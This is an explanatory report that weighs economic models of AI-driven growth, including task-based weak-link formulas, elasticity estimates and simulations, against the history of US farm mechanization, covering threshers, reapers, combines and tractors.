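# Could Physical-World Bottlenecks Slow an AI-Driven Economic Takeoff? Evidence from Farm Mechanization

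## What would an AI-driven takeoff be, and what could hold it back?

An AI-driven takeoff would be a lasting increase in economic growth to several times its historical rate, caused by artificial intelligence. It has not happened, and economists disagree about whether it could happen soon. Much of the disagreement is about the physical world. Software can already write, calculate and plan very quickly, but people or machines still have to dig foundations and pick fruit, and nobody knows how long that work would hold back the rest of the economy. Farming is a useful precedent because machines gradually took over most of the physical work in what was once the largest industry, but took over some tasks much later than others.

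### How much growth would count as a takeoff

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly changed the rate. On one reading, which Jones calls pessimistic but possible, growth would have slowed without them, and AI is simply the next invention to keep it at 2%.

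The world economy as a whole has grown a little faster, by about 3% a year since 1900, partly because the population grew too. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether AI could raise that rate tenfold, to 30% a year, and called such growth "explosive". Later writers have mostly kept this threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened it slightly by requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

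| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |

Davidson illustrates the last row with electrification, which took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

A takeoff need not be explosive. A rich economy that grew by 10% a year for decades would qualify. Poorer countries have sometimes grown very fast by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, but the leading economy has to wait for new technology, and its trend growth per person has never exceeded 3% a year, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. That growth has been steady for 150 years, but this is weak evidence that it will never speed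 up, because growth has sped up enormously before. Ten thousand years ago, the world economy took about 3,000 years to double, by Davidson's very uncertain figures.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI is strong at work done through a computer, and it is improving fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can finish. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

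The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. An AI agent has to do each project from start to finish, to the standard a client would expect from a professional (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

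People still do better than AI at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). So AI cannot yet do most of the thinking work in an economy, but at the present pace of progress it makes sense to ask what would happen if it could.

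### Tasks and weak links

Economists who study automation often describe an economy as a long list of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives "till the soil" and "plant the seed" as examples. In its model, the list stays the same while the methods change. People first tilled by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now till with a GPS-guided tractor. Businesses automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, so automation depends on wages as well as engineering.

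A cognitive task is work that a person could do remotely through a computer, such as bookkeeping or designing a bridge. A physical task requires moving, handling or sensing things on the spot. Most jobs involve both, since farmers keep accounts and architects visit building sites. Physical work also takes thought. A fruit picker judges ripeness at a glance, and such effortless perception has proved harder to automate than formal reasoning, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. AI needs only a computer to do cognitive tasks, but it also needs a robot or other machine to do physical ones.

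Suppose the plans, quotes and orders for a new house take two months and construction takes ten. If AI cuts the paperwork to an afternoon, the family moves in after about ten months instead of twelve. If AI then becomes a thousand times faster, the family saves at most another afternoon. Construction has become the weak link, or bottleneck, which is a task that limits total output however well the other tasks go.

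The example is too rigid in one respect, because better planning might make up for some of the missing labor. For instance, plans might call for parts that a factory can make in advance, so that the builders need fewer weeks on site. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough planning could eventually replace the builders entirely. If it is below 1, every input is essential, and the number of houses stays finite even with unlimited planning.

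Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. Within a single task they treat people and machines as perfect substitutes, so a robot can replace a bricklayer completely. But a larger supply of drawings cannot replace bricklaying, whether a robot or a person does it. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is about how far below 1 σ is and how long some tasks will still need people.

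A cost share is the fraction of total production cost that goes to one input or group of tasks, and it gives a first estimate of how much the economy gains when that input or group of tasks becomes cheaper. Software is about 2% of the US economy. If all of it became free, output would rise by only a limited amount, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) observes. An input with a small cost share can still be important, since the share can be small because the input has already become cheap.

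When σ is below 1 and an input becomes cheaper, buyers use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it, and a larger share on inputs that are still scarce. The Gradient illustrates this with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because essays can't replace buildings and people spend a growing share of their income on buildings. Computers have followed a similar course. Jones notes that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

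To read the farm record, we also need total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. A farm that harvests 10% more wheat from the same land, labor, machinery and fuel has raised its TFP by 10%. A farm that swaps ten workers for a tractor gets far more wheat per worker, but if the tractor costs as much as the ten workers did, the farm's TFP has not changed. Jones and Tonetti argue that businesses in general tend to switch to a machine just when it costs the same as the workers it replaces, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do, and tasks still done by people miss that faster improvement.

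### Physical things that might run short

If thinking became cheap, several physical things could turn into the weak link.

- Manual labor is the most obvious. Even research depends on it: an AI that has read every paper in biology still needs someone to move liquids between test tubes, to borrow The Gradient's example.
- Some of the machines that could replace this labor do not exist yet. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damaged the soil, and the tractor spread only after the internal combustion engine arrived, as Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, recounts.
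- Materials have to come out of the ground, and AI does not create more ground.
- Energy supply would have to grow along with the machines that use it. Erdil and Besiroglu name energy, land and capital (buildings and equipment) as inputs that an economy may be unable to increase quickly.
- Construction stands between a design and its use, whether the design is for a house, a power station or a robot factory.
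- Waiting time is the hardest of these to buy off. Crops ripen and concrete sets at their own pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid progress overall, but they too expect less of a speed-up in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

Laws and institutions could slow growth as well, but they are a separate matter from physical limits.

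This list doesn't show how much these bottlenecks would slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly complain that people who appeal to bottlenecks rarely quantify them. Every economy has limits, so we need to know how much growth a given limit would allow, and for how long. A copper shortage that began to constrain growth only after the economy had grown tenfold would not have prevented a takeoff.

This report focuses mainly on manual labor because farm machines replaced human and animal muscle. Their history is less informative about the supply of electricity or the length of a drug trial.

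### Why farming is a useful test

For most of recorded history, farming employed more people than anything else, so its mechanization was a large event. It is also well measured, because governments have long counted farms, crops and animals, and historians can often date the spread of a particular machine. Farm work is almost wholly physical, and tasks like plowing could not be done remotely.

The greatest advantage of the farm comparison is that farms mechanized one task at a time. Plowing, sowing, weeding and harvesting each needed a different machine, and so did different crops. Machines were cutting wheat about a century before they picked much cotton. For long periods, farms used machines for some tasks and did others by hand. An economy with excellent AI and mediocre robots would be in much the same position.

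General-purpose inventions were slow to reach the fields. Roots of Progress points out that farmers were still plowing with horses two hundred years after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. For a while, engines even made horses more useful. Railroads carried goods between cities but not to the farm gate, so horses became the bottleneck in transport and demand for them rose. According to the US agricultural census of 1860, the effect of railroads on horses was to "tend to increase their number and value".

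One objection to using farms as a guide is that AI may be able to design the machines that replace the remaining workers, whereas a steam engine could not design a tractor. Farming was also one industry among many, and the people who left it found work elsewhere. The farm record can still show how long physical tasks took to mechanize, and why. How much AI would shorten such delays depends on their causes.

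### Two rival predictions

On the fast view, AI overcomes physical bottlenecks within years. Davidson argues that for thousands of years new ideas fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. This loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI could restore it, because new ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson adds the demanding condition that AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including running factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

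On the slow view, the hard tasks take decades to automate, and growth stays near its old rate until most of them have been. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less in the near term, with AI adding under 2% to US output over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

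Despite these numbers, the two sides partly agree. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, and Davidson accepts that any essential task that still requires people could hold it back. But people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two debaters both imagined AI at work throughout the economy, yet one gave explosive growth a 65% chance and the other 10% to 20%.

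The fast and slow predictions differ mainly on how long the last tasks will take to automate, and the history of farm mechanization offers some evidence. If the hardest farm tasks were mechanized soon after someone worked out how to build the right machine, the delay lay mostly in invention, which AI could speed up a great deal. That would favor the fast prediction. The slow prediction would gain support if farmers went decades without buying machines that worked because labor was cheap, or if they had to breed new crops and rearrange their fields before the machines were useful.

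## How much would the economy grow if AI automated only thinking?

Suppose AI could do every cognitive task for free tomorrow, while robots stayed as they are. On a common assumption about how well thinking can replace physical work, output would rise by half. It might double or triple over the following years as workers changed jobs and businesses invested. Growth would then slow again, since people would still have to do the physical tasks. Most models that predict much faster growth assume that AI automates physical work as well.

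### The weak-link formula

Jones and Tonetti work out what happens when some tasks become free and unlimited and nothing else changes. Let C be the amount of cognitive work, and P the amount of everything else, including physical labor and the use of machines and buildings. Total output, Y, depends on both:

Y^(−r) = a × C^(−r) + b × P^(−r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how important each kind of task is. When σ is below 1, r is positive, so more cognitive work makes C^(−r) smaller. If cognitive work becomes unlimited, the C term shrinks to zero. Only the P term remains, and it determines the new level of output, Y₁:

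Y₁^(−r) = b × P^(−r)

In a competitive market, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the sum in the first equation. So if cognitive tasks have cost share s, the P term made up 1 − s of the original sum. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (Y₁/Y)^(−r) = 1 − s, which rearranges to

Y₁/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, r is 1 and the shares add up like stretches of time. The house in the earlier example took twelve months, two of them for paperwork. Without the paperwork, a builder finishes houses 1.2 times as fast, which is also what the formula gives when s = 1/6.

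Jones and Tonetti set s at one-third for the whole economy. Workers receive about two-thirds of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. That seems about right. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* cites a finding by the economists Dingel and Neiman that jobs people could do entirely from home account for roughly 46% of US wages, and 46% of two-thirds is 31%.

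The table shows how many times larger the economy would become, with free software for comparison.

| σ | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |

These gains happen only once, so they would not produce the lasting rise in growth that a takeoff requires. If the 50% gain arrived over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that decade, which would be extraordinary, but growth would then return to its old rate.

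The formula also implies that most of the gain from automation comes late. At σ = 0.5, output rises 1.5-fold when a third of costs disappear, threefold when two-thirds do and twentyfold when 95% do. At σ = 0.3, output rises less than fourfold even when 95% of costs disappear. This is why Jones expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### How well can thinking replace physical work?

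The choice of σ matters enormously, and economists have not settled it. Jones and Tonetti have themselves changed their minds. In January 2026 they set σ at 0.5, which is a common choice in this kind of model. In March they lowered it to 0.3, mostly because they read the same literature differently. By July they were apparently using 0.2, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticizes their paper. The gain from free cognitive work thus fell from 50% to 19% and then to 11% in about six months. (Jones and Tonetti give the middle figure as 18%.)

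Their main evidence is indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily businesses can replace workers with capital, and most estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7. When wages rise, a business can spend less on labor-heavy tasks or automate whole tasks. σ measures only the first response, but the estimates include both, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. By this reasoning, 0.5 is already a rather high value for σ.

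The history of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. As computing power became cheaper, the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose at first, from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to about 3%. This is probably the most relevant evidence we have, because computers made one kind of cognitive work almost free. But they did only that kind, and an AI that could both calculate a building's loads and redesign the building might replace more physical work than a computer that only calculates the loads.

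Epoch AI argues for a much higher σ, well above 1, based partly on evidence from the pandemic, when about a third of US workers started working from home. GDP fell by 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Epoch AI argues that it should have fallen further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting a model to these data gives a σ of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against taking the exact number seriously.

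The shift to remote work during the pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ between tasks. Accountants who began working from home in 2020 were still doing accounts, and warehouse workers still had to go to the warehouse. Epoch AI accepts that the pandemic may have only revealed how many tasks people could always have done remotely. In that case, AI could automate a larger share of the economy, which would also increase the gains, but physical tasks would be no easier to replace.

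Epoch AI also points to research on skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between the two groups at 1 to 3. Journals seem to have favored low estimates, so the review found that the true value might be nearer 4. However, these studies compare types of worker rather than types of task. A graduate can carry boxes and a warehouse worker can fill in a spreadsheet, so the two groups can replace each other even where the tasks cannot.

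For the first years after a breakthrough in AI, a σ of 0.5 or less seems more plausible than one above 1, because existing buildings, machines and habits would limit how much thinking could replace physical work. A low σ is a less reliable guide to later decades, because all these estimates come from economies in which thinking was expensive and nobody had much reason to find out how much physical work an unlimited amount of it could save.

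### What happens when workers and businesses adjust

The weak-link formula leaves the displaced workers idle. It also holds the amount of capital fixed, although a richer economy can build more machines and buildings. A small example shows how much this matters. Take an economy with three inputs that have equal cost shares: cognitive labor (C), physical labor (P) and capital (K). Each starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, output is

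Y = 3/(1/C + 1/P + 1/K)

which also starts at 1. When cognitive labor becomes unlimited, 1/C drops to zero and output rises to 3/2, as in the formula. If all the displaced workers then move to physical jobs, P doubles and output reaches 3/(1/2 + 1), or 2. If capital doubles as well, output reaches 3.

| Change, each added to the last | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labor becomes free | 1.5 | 1.19 |
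| Displaced workers all take physical jobs | 2 | 1.48 |
| Capital doubles | 3 | 2.38 |

At either value of σ, the adjustments add more than free cognition does by itself, so the 50% figure is not an upper limit on what cognitive AI could do for the economy. But with twice as many physical workers and unlimited capital, output in this example approaches a limit of 6, because physical labor is then the only scarce input and no office workers are left to retrain.

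The adjustments would also take time. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a fifth of its output and that 5% of its capital wears out each year. At those rates, capital in the three-input example would take about eight years to double. Workers might need longer to adjust, since a software engineer would have to retrain to become an electrician. How so many newcomers would affect manual wages is a separate question.

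Epoch AI made a similar calculation for remote work. It used the AI model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. It then assumed that AI would increase the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000 times, and that half of the displaced workers would switch to other tasks. At σ = 0.5, GDP about doubles. The added remote work alone multiplies GDP by about 1.5, as in the weak-link formula, and the workers who switch tasks account for the rest. Epoch AI leaves capital out of the calculation, in effect assuming that it keeps up.

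At σ = 10, which Epoch AI thinks more likely, GDP grows more than tenfold. If that took a decade, growth would average over 25% a year, compared with a little over 7% in the cautious case, which differs only in its value of σ.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed model of an economy in which AI automates only thinking. They set σ at 0.5 and assume no rapid advances in robotics. In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. The middle one is close to what the public expects, judging by their survey of 10,980 US adults.

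In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Such growth is possible in a weak-link economy because a large one-time gain arrives within a few years. It could not continue for long after AI had automated all cognitive work. Despite this growth, many workers have trouble moving to other jobs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

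AI could help sustain growth by making scientific discoveries, but research needs physical work too. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They regard this as a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research speeds up automation. Their analysis stops at 2030, largely because they do not model what robots might do after that.

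### A simulation of gradual automation

Because automation has never stopped at a fixed list of tasks, Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines take over more physical and cognitive tasks every year. In this model, new ideas improve machines, so they can do more tasks more cheaply than people. The extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. Fitting the model to US private business since 1950, they estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

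Growth speeds up very slowly in the simulation. In the January 2026 version, output per person is 4% above its old trend after about 20 years and 19% above after 40. The March version gives 3% and 13%, and Jones presented figures of 4% and 15% in May. The forecast has changed little, although σ fell sharply after January. Each time, Jones and Tonetti adjusted the other parts of the model to fit the same history.

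Long-run growth depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks, although the three cases Jones and Tonetti consider look almost identical for the next 75 years. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth rises for generations, slowly approaching 19% a year in the March version.

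These results assume that AI continues the pattern of the past. Jones and Tonetti also try an alternative in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. They estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in private business as a whole, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. With the larger gap, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In Jones's May figures, it reaches 13% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer describes a possible economy.

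That would be a takeoff, even though σ is only 0.3 in the March version. Weak links slow growth until machines overcome them, and how long that takes depends on how fast machines improve. A smaller boost also matters. In the January version, if AI made research 25% more productive than the historical pattern implies, output after 20 years would be 22% above trend instead of 4%.

The weakest part of the simulation is the measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti decided that having research assistants study the history of each industry would take too much work, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

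Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in the January version they warned that the numbers would probably change. They also tested what would happen if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate. The speed advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year in the main results to 0.1. The claim that past growth came mainly from fast-improving machines then has very little support. Because language models can invent plausible statistics, readers might reasonably want a second estimate to compare with the 1.7%.

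The data also end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* argues that AI has since become general enough to break the old trend, because what a system learns on one task now helps it with others. Its author expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The historical data don't support so bold a forecast, but they could not have shown such a break if it had only just begun. Jones, by contrast, points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that made them look close.

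### Why other models predict explosive growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018), one of the papers that Jones and Tonetti build on, also models bottlenecks. Growth can still explode in its model, provided that AI takes over every task in both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth also relies on AI automating both.

Full automation makes such a difference because it removes the need for human labor, the one input that an economy cannot quickly produce more of. Factories can build more machines, but raising a worker takes about twenty years. Once machines can do all the work, the economy can reinvest its output in more machines of every kind, and doubling them roughly doubles output. If the machines also do research, each doubling can come sooner than the last.

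Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) simulates this process in more detail. Investment buys chips and better software, which together determine how much effective computing power AI has. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and do each on a larger scale. The resulting output pays for further investment. Users can change most of the assumptions, including how quickly businesses can build up capital and whether some resource, such as land, is in fixed supply. They can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce.

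*GATE* includes bottlenecks, but it does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, which Epoch AI lists among its limitations. In the model, enough computing power automates bricklaying in the same way as bookkeeping. The model is therefore useful for asking how fast an economy could grow if AI could do everything, but not very useful for asking how long physical work would slow that growth.

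| Model | What AI automates | σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January version | More tasks each year, at the historical pace | 0.5 | Output 19% above trend after 40 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry version | More tasks each year, much faster | 0.3 | Growth close to 10% a year by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 0.5 | Growth of 15% a year in 2030 |
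| Epoch AI, cautious case | All remote work | 0.5 | Output about doubles |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | All remote work | 10 | Output grows more than tenfold |

Epoch AI's optimistic case is unusual because it gets a huge expansion from cognitive work alone, which requires a very high σ. The other fast models assume that machines will soon do nearly all essential work, including physical work. This is the main assumption that separates them from the slow models. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But Jones and Tonetti's model includes weak links and still produces explosive growth once machines have taken over the last human tasks, though they expect this to take much longer.

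*weak links and limits to economic growth* goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This is a little too strong. If robots replaced every worker but power stations could not keep up, σ would still determine how much the electricity shortage reduced output. The post includes energy among the expected limits on growth after 2030. But it is right that an economy short of power stations could grow far faster than one short of people, because robots can build power stations.

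### Can computing power alone automate physical work?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates how long physical automation would lag behind cognitive automation. Bara starts from a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any human work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over every task that growth depends on, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. Bara adds Moravec's paradox to this model by assuming that physical work needs far more computing power than cognitive work.

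In Bara's numerical example, AI needs 10^14 calculations to replace an hour of cognitive work and 10^21 to replace an hour of physical work. People supply 10^9 hours of labor a year. To replace them all, AI needs 10^23 calculations a year for cognitive work and 10^30 for physical work. It starts with 10^22 a year, and its computing power grows by 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, when its computing power has grown tenfold, and physical work after 92 years, when it has grown 100-million-fold.

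These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. AI computing power has recently grown much faster than 22% a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimates, the same increases would take about 2.5 years and 20 years.

Neither pair of dates is very useful as a forecast. A billion hours a year is the work of about 500,000 full-time workers, which is far too few. Bara also gives the starting figure of 10^22 both as calculations per second and as calculations per year, which differ by a factor of about 30 million. If the figure is per second, AI already has more than enough computing power for all the cognitive work in the example, and physical automation is less than six years away even at 22% growth.

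The gap between the two dates is more reliable, because these errors would move both dates by the same amount. The gap is about 80 years at 22% growth and 18 years at 2.5-fold growth. Both figures depend on the assumption that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. The figures Bara cites for language models and robots allow a ratio anywhere from a hundred to ten million. If the ratio is a hundred, physical automation would come only five years after cognitive automation at 2.5-fold growth.

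Bara's model also contains no robots. Computing power can guide a gripper, but somebody has to build the gripper, and the model leaves out its price. The delay could therefore be longer than any of these figures, even if the software were ready.

Bara also sets σ between cognitive and physical work at 1. At that value, human workers can keep a large share of income without slowing growth very much. When AI does all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work, output in the example grows about half as fast as computing power, or 10% a year. If computing power instead grew 2.5-fold a year, output would grow by almost 60% a year, even with people still doing all the physical work. That seems hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer a σ below 1.

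### What the latest growth figures can show

We cannot yet tell from official US growth figures for 2025 and 2026 which of these models is right, because most of them predict very similar growth for the first few years. In the January simulation by Jones and Tonetti, an extra 4% of output over 20 years is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year, and notes that many people would not notice this from one year to the next. Even the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues hardly diverge before 2027, though they end up very far apart.

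Errors in growth statistics can be as large as AI's effect on growth. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, US growth figures are about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States, and the error could reach 2 points by 2028. Building data centers also adds to GDP before the AI in them produces anything, so an investment boom can look like an AI productivity boom. Output per hour worked is a somewhat better guide, though it also rises and falls with the business cycle.

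An extreme acceleration would be much easier to see, since even two or three years of 10% growth would be unmistakable against the usual 2% or so. If growth is still about 2% in 2030, the extreme scenario will have been wrong about the timing. But we could infer almost nothing from that about a takeoff in the 2040s, because in Jones and Tonetti's simulation the economy that eventually explodes and the one that eventually stagnates still look alike at the end of the century.

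## How fast did machines replace farm work, and what did that do to growth?

American farms took well over a century to mechanize, and national growth hardly changed while they did. In 1820, 72% of American workers farmed, according to *Agriculture* (2006) in Historical Statistics of the United States. Today fewer than 2% do, and they grow far more food. This large change in the biggest industry didn't cause a surge in growth, partly because each machine took decades to spread and partly because farming became a smaller part of the economy as it became more productive.

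### From first machine to general use

A reaper cuts standing grain, a thresher separates the grain from the straw, and a combine does both as it crosses the field. The dates below are approximate, because inventors often built several versions before one worked well. "General use" means nearly all farms, or nearly all of the crop, depended on the machine.

| Machine | First working version | Regular US sales | General use | Years from sales to general use |
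|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher | 1780s (Scotland) | 1830s | 1860s | about 30 |
| Reaper | 1831 | 1840s | about 1880 | about 40 |
| Combine | 1830s | 1880s | 1950s | about 70 |
| Gasoline tractor | 1892 | 1900s | about 1960 | about 55 |
| Cotton picker | 1930s | 1940s | late 1960s | about 20 |
| Tomato harvester | about 1960 | early 1960s | late 1960s | under 10 |

Farmers took longest to adopt the combine. Early models needed a large team of horses and suited California's dry summers, so most wheat farmers elsewhere kept using the reaper and thresher until they had tractors.

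Once farmers could buy them, the cotton picker and the tomato harvester spread much faster than the combine and the tractor. Inventors had been patenting cotton pickers since 1850, so most of the delay came before the machine worked, while a large part of the delay for the combine and the tractor came after the first sales. The picker and the tomato harvester also had an easier start because they came later, when farms already had engines, fuel and mechanics.

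These delays are long compared with those of other inventions, but not extraordinary. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a survey of 265 innovations. Most of them took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, but steam locomotives took 54 years.

### Why early tractors could not replace horses

The first gasoline tractors were modeled on giant steam machines. Steam plowing and threshing machines could weigh over 30,000 pounds, and a steam-powered thresher saved little money if horses still had to pull it, as *What steam power and generative AI have in common* explains. The early gasoline tractors could plow, break up soil and power other machines by a belt while parked. But they could not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses.

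Engineers removed these limits one at a time over about thirty years. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, pick out several steps:

- In 1913 the Bull became the first small, agile tractor.
- In 1917 Henry Ford began to mass-produce the Fordson, which weighed only a few thousand pounds. Ford cut its price from $625 to $395 in 1922.
- In 1924 the McCormick-Deering Farmall became the first general-purpose tractor, able to work among growing row crops. It was also one of the first with a power take-off, a connection that lets the engine drive whatever machine the tractor is pulling.
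- In 1932 Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tires on its new models. They reduced vibration, made the tractor useful for hauling, and in some jobs raised its pulling efficiency by as much as 50%.

Less visible parts also mattered. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, found that without improved air filters his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.

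Farmers adopted these improvements quickly. General-purpose models rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Within six years of the first rubber tires, 95% of new tractors had them. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from nearly 20 million in 1930 to under 3 million in 1960.

### How slowly did the tractor really spread?

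How fast tractors took over depends on whether we count pulling power or farms with tractors. Tractors supplied most of the pulling power long before most farms owned one, because large farms bought them first and one tractor could do the work of many horses.

| | 1920 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 4% | 23% | 47% | 72% |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

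Purchases changed faster still. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by the mid-1920s, horses usually made up only 15% to 30% of the pulling power farms added each year. Breeders could see demand falling, and by 1931 they were raising about half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep the number of farm animals steady. But farmers kept the animals they had, and the average age of a farm horse or mule rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Anyone tracking whether robots are replacing manual workers should probably look at what businesses are buying, as well as how many people still do the work.

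Horses also became cheaper as tractors displaced them. The real price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and feed prices fell too. This helped horses compete for longer, especially in the South, so tractor adoption in one region delayed it in another. Some Caterpillar dealers in California, for example, sent southern buyers the horses they had accepted as part payment for tractors.

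### Bad machines or cheap labor?

Many economic historians have concluded that farmers were too slow to buy tractors. One of them, Sally Clarke, calculated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the delay to the machines themselves. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, they estimate how much different causes raised the odds that a farm had a tractor. Larger farms account for about 8% of the increase, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages for another 22%. Most of the rest comes from changes over time that the data do not measure directly, including better tractors and the spread of information.

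Farmers could get around the limits of a small farm, which helps explain why farm size had only a small effect. Owners of small farms could plow their neighbors' land for a fee, and around 1920 at least 40% of tractors did some work of this kind. Others bought or rented more land. In an early survey of North and South Dakota, 44% of tractor buyers had added land, by an average of 139 acres.

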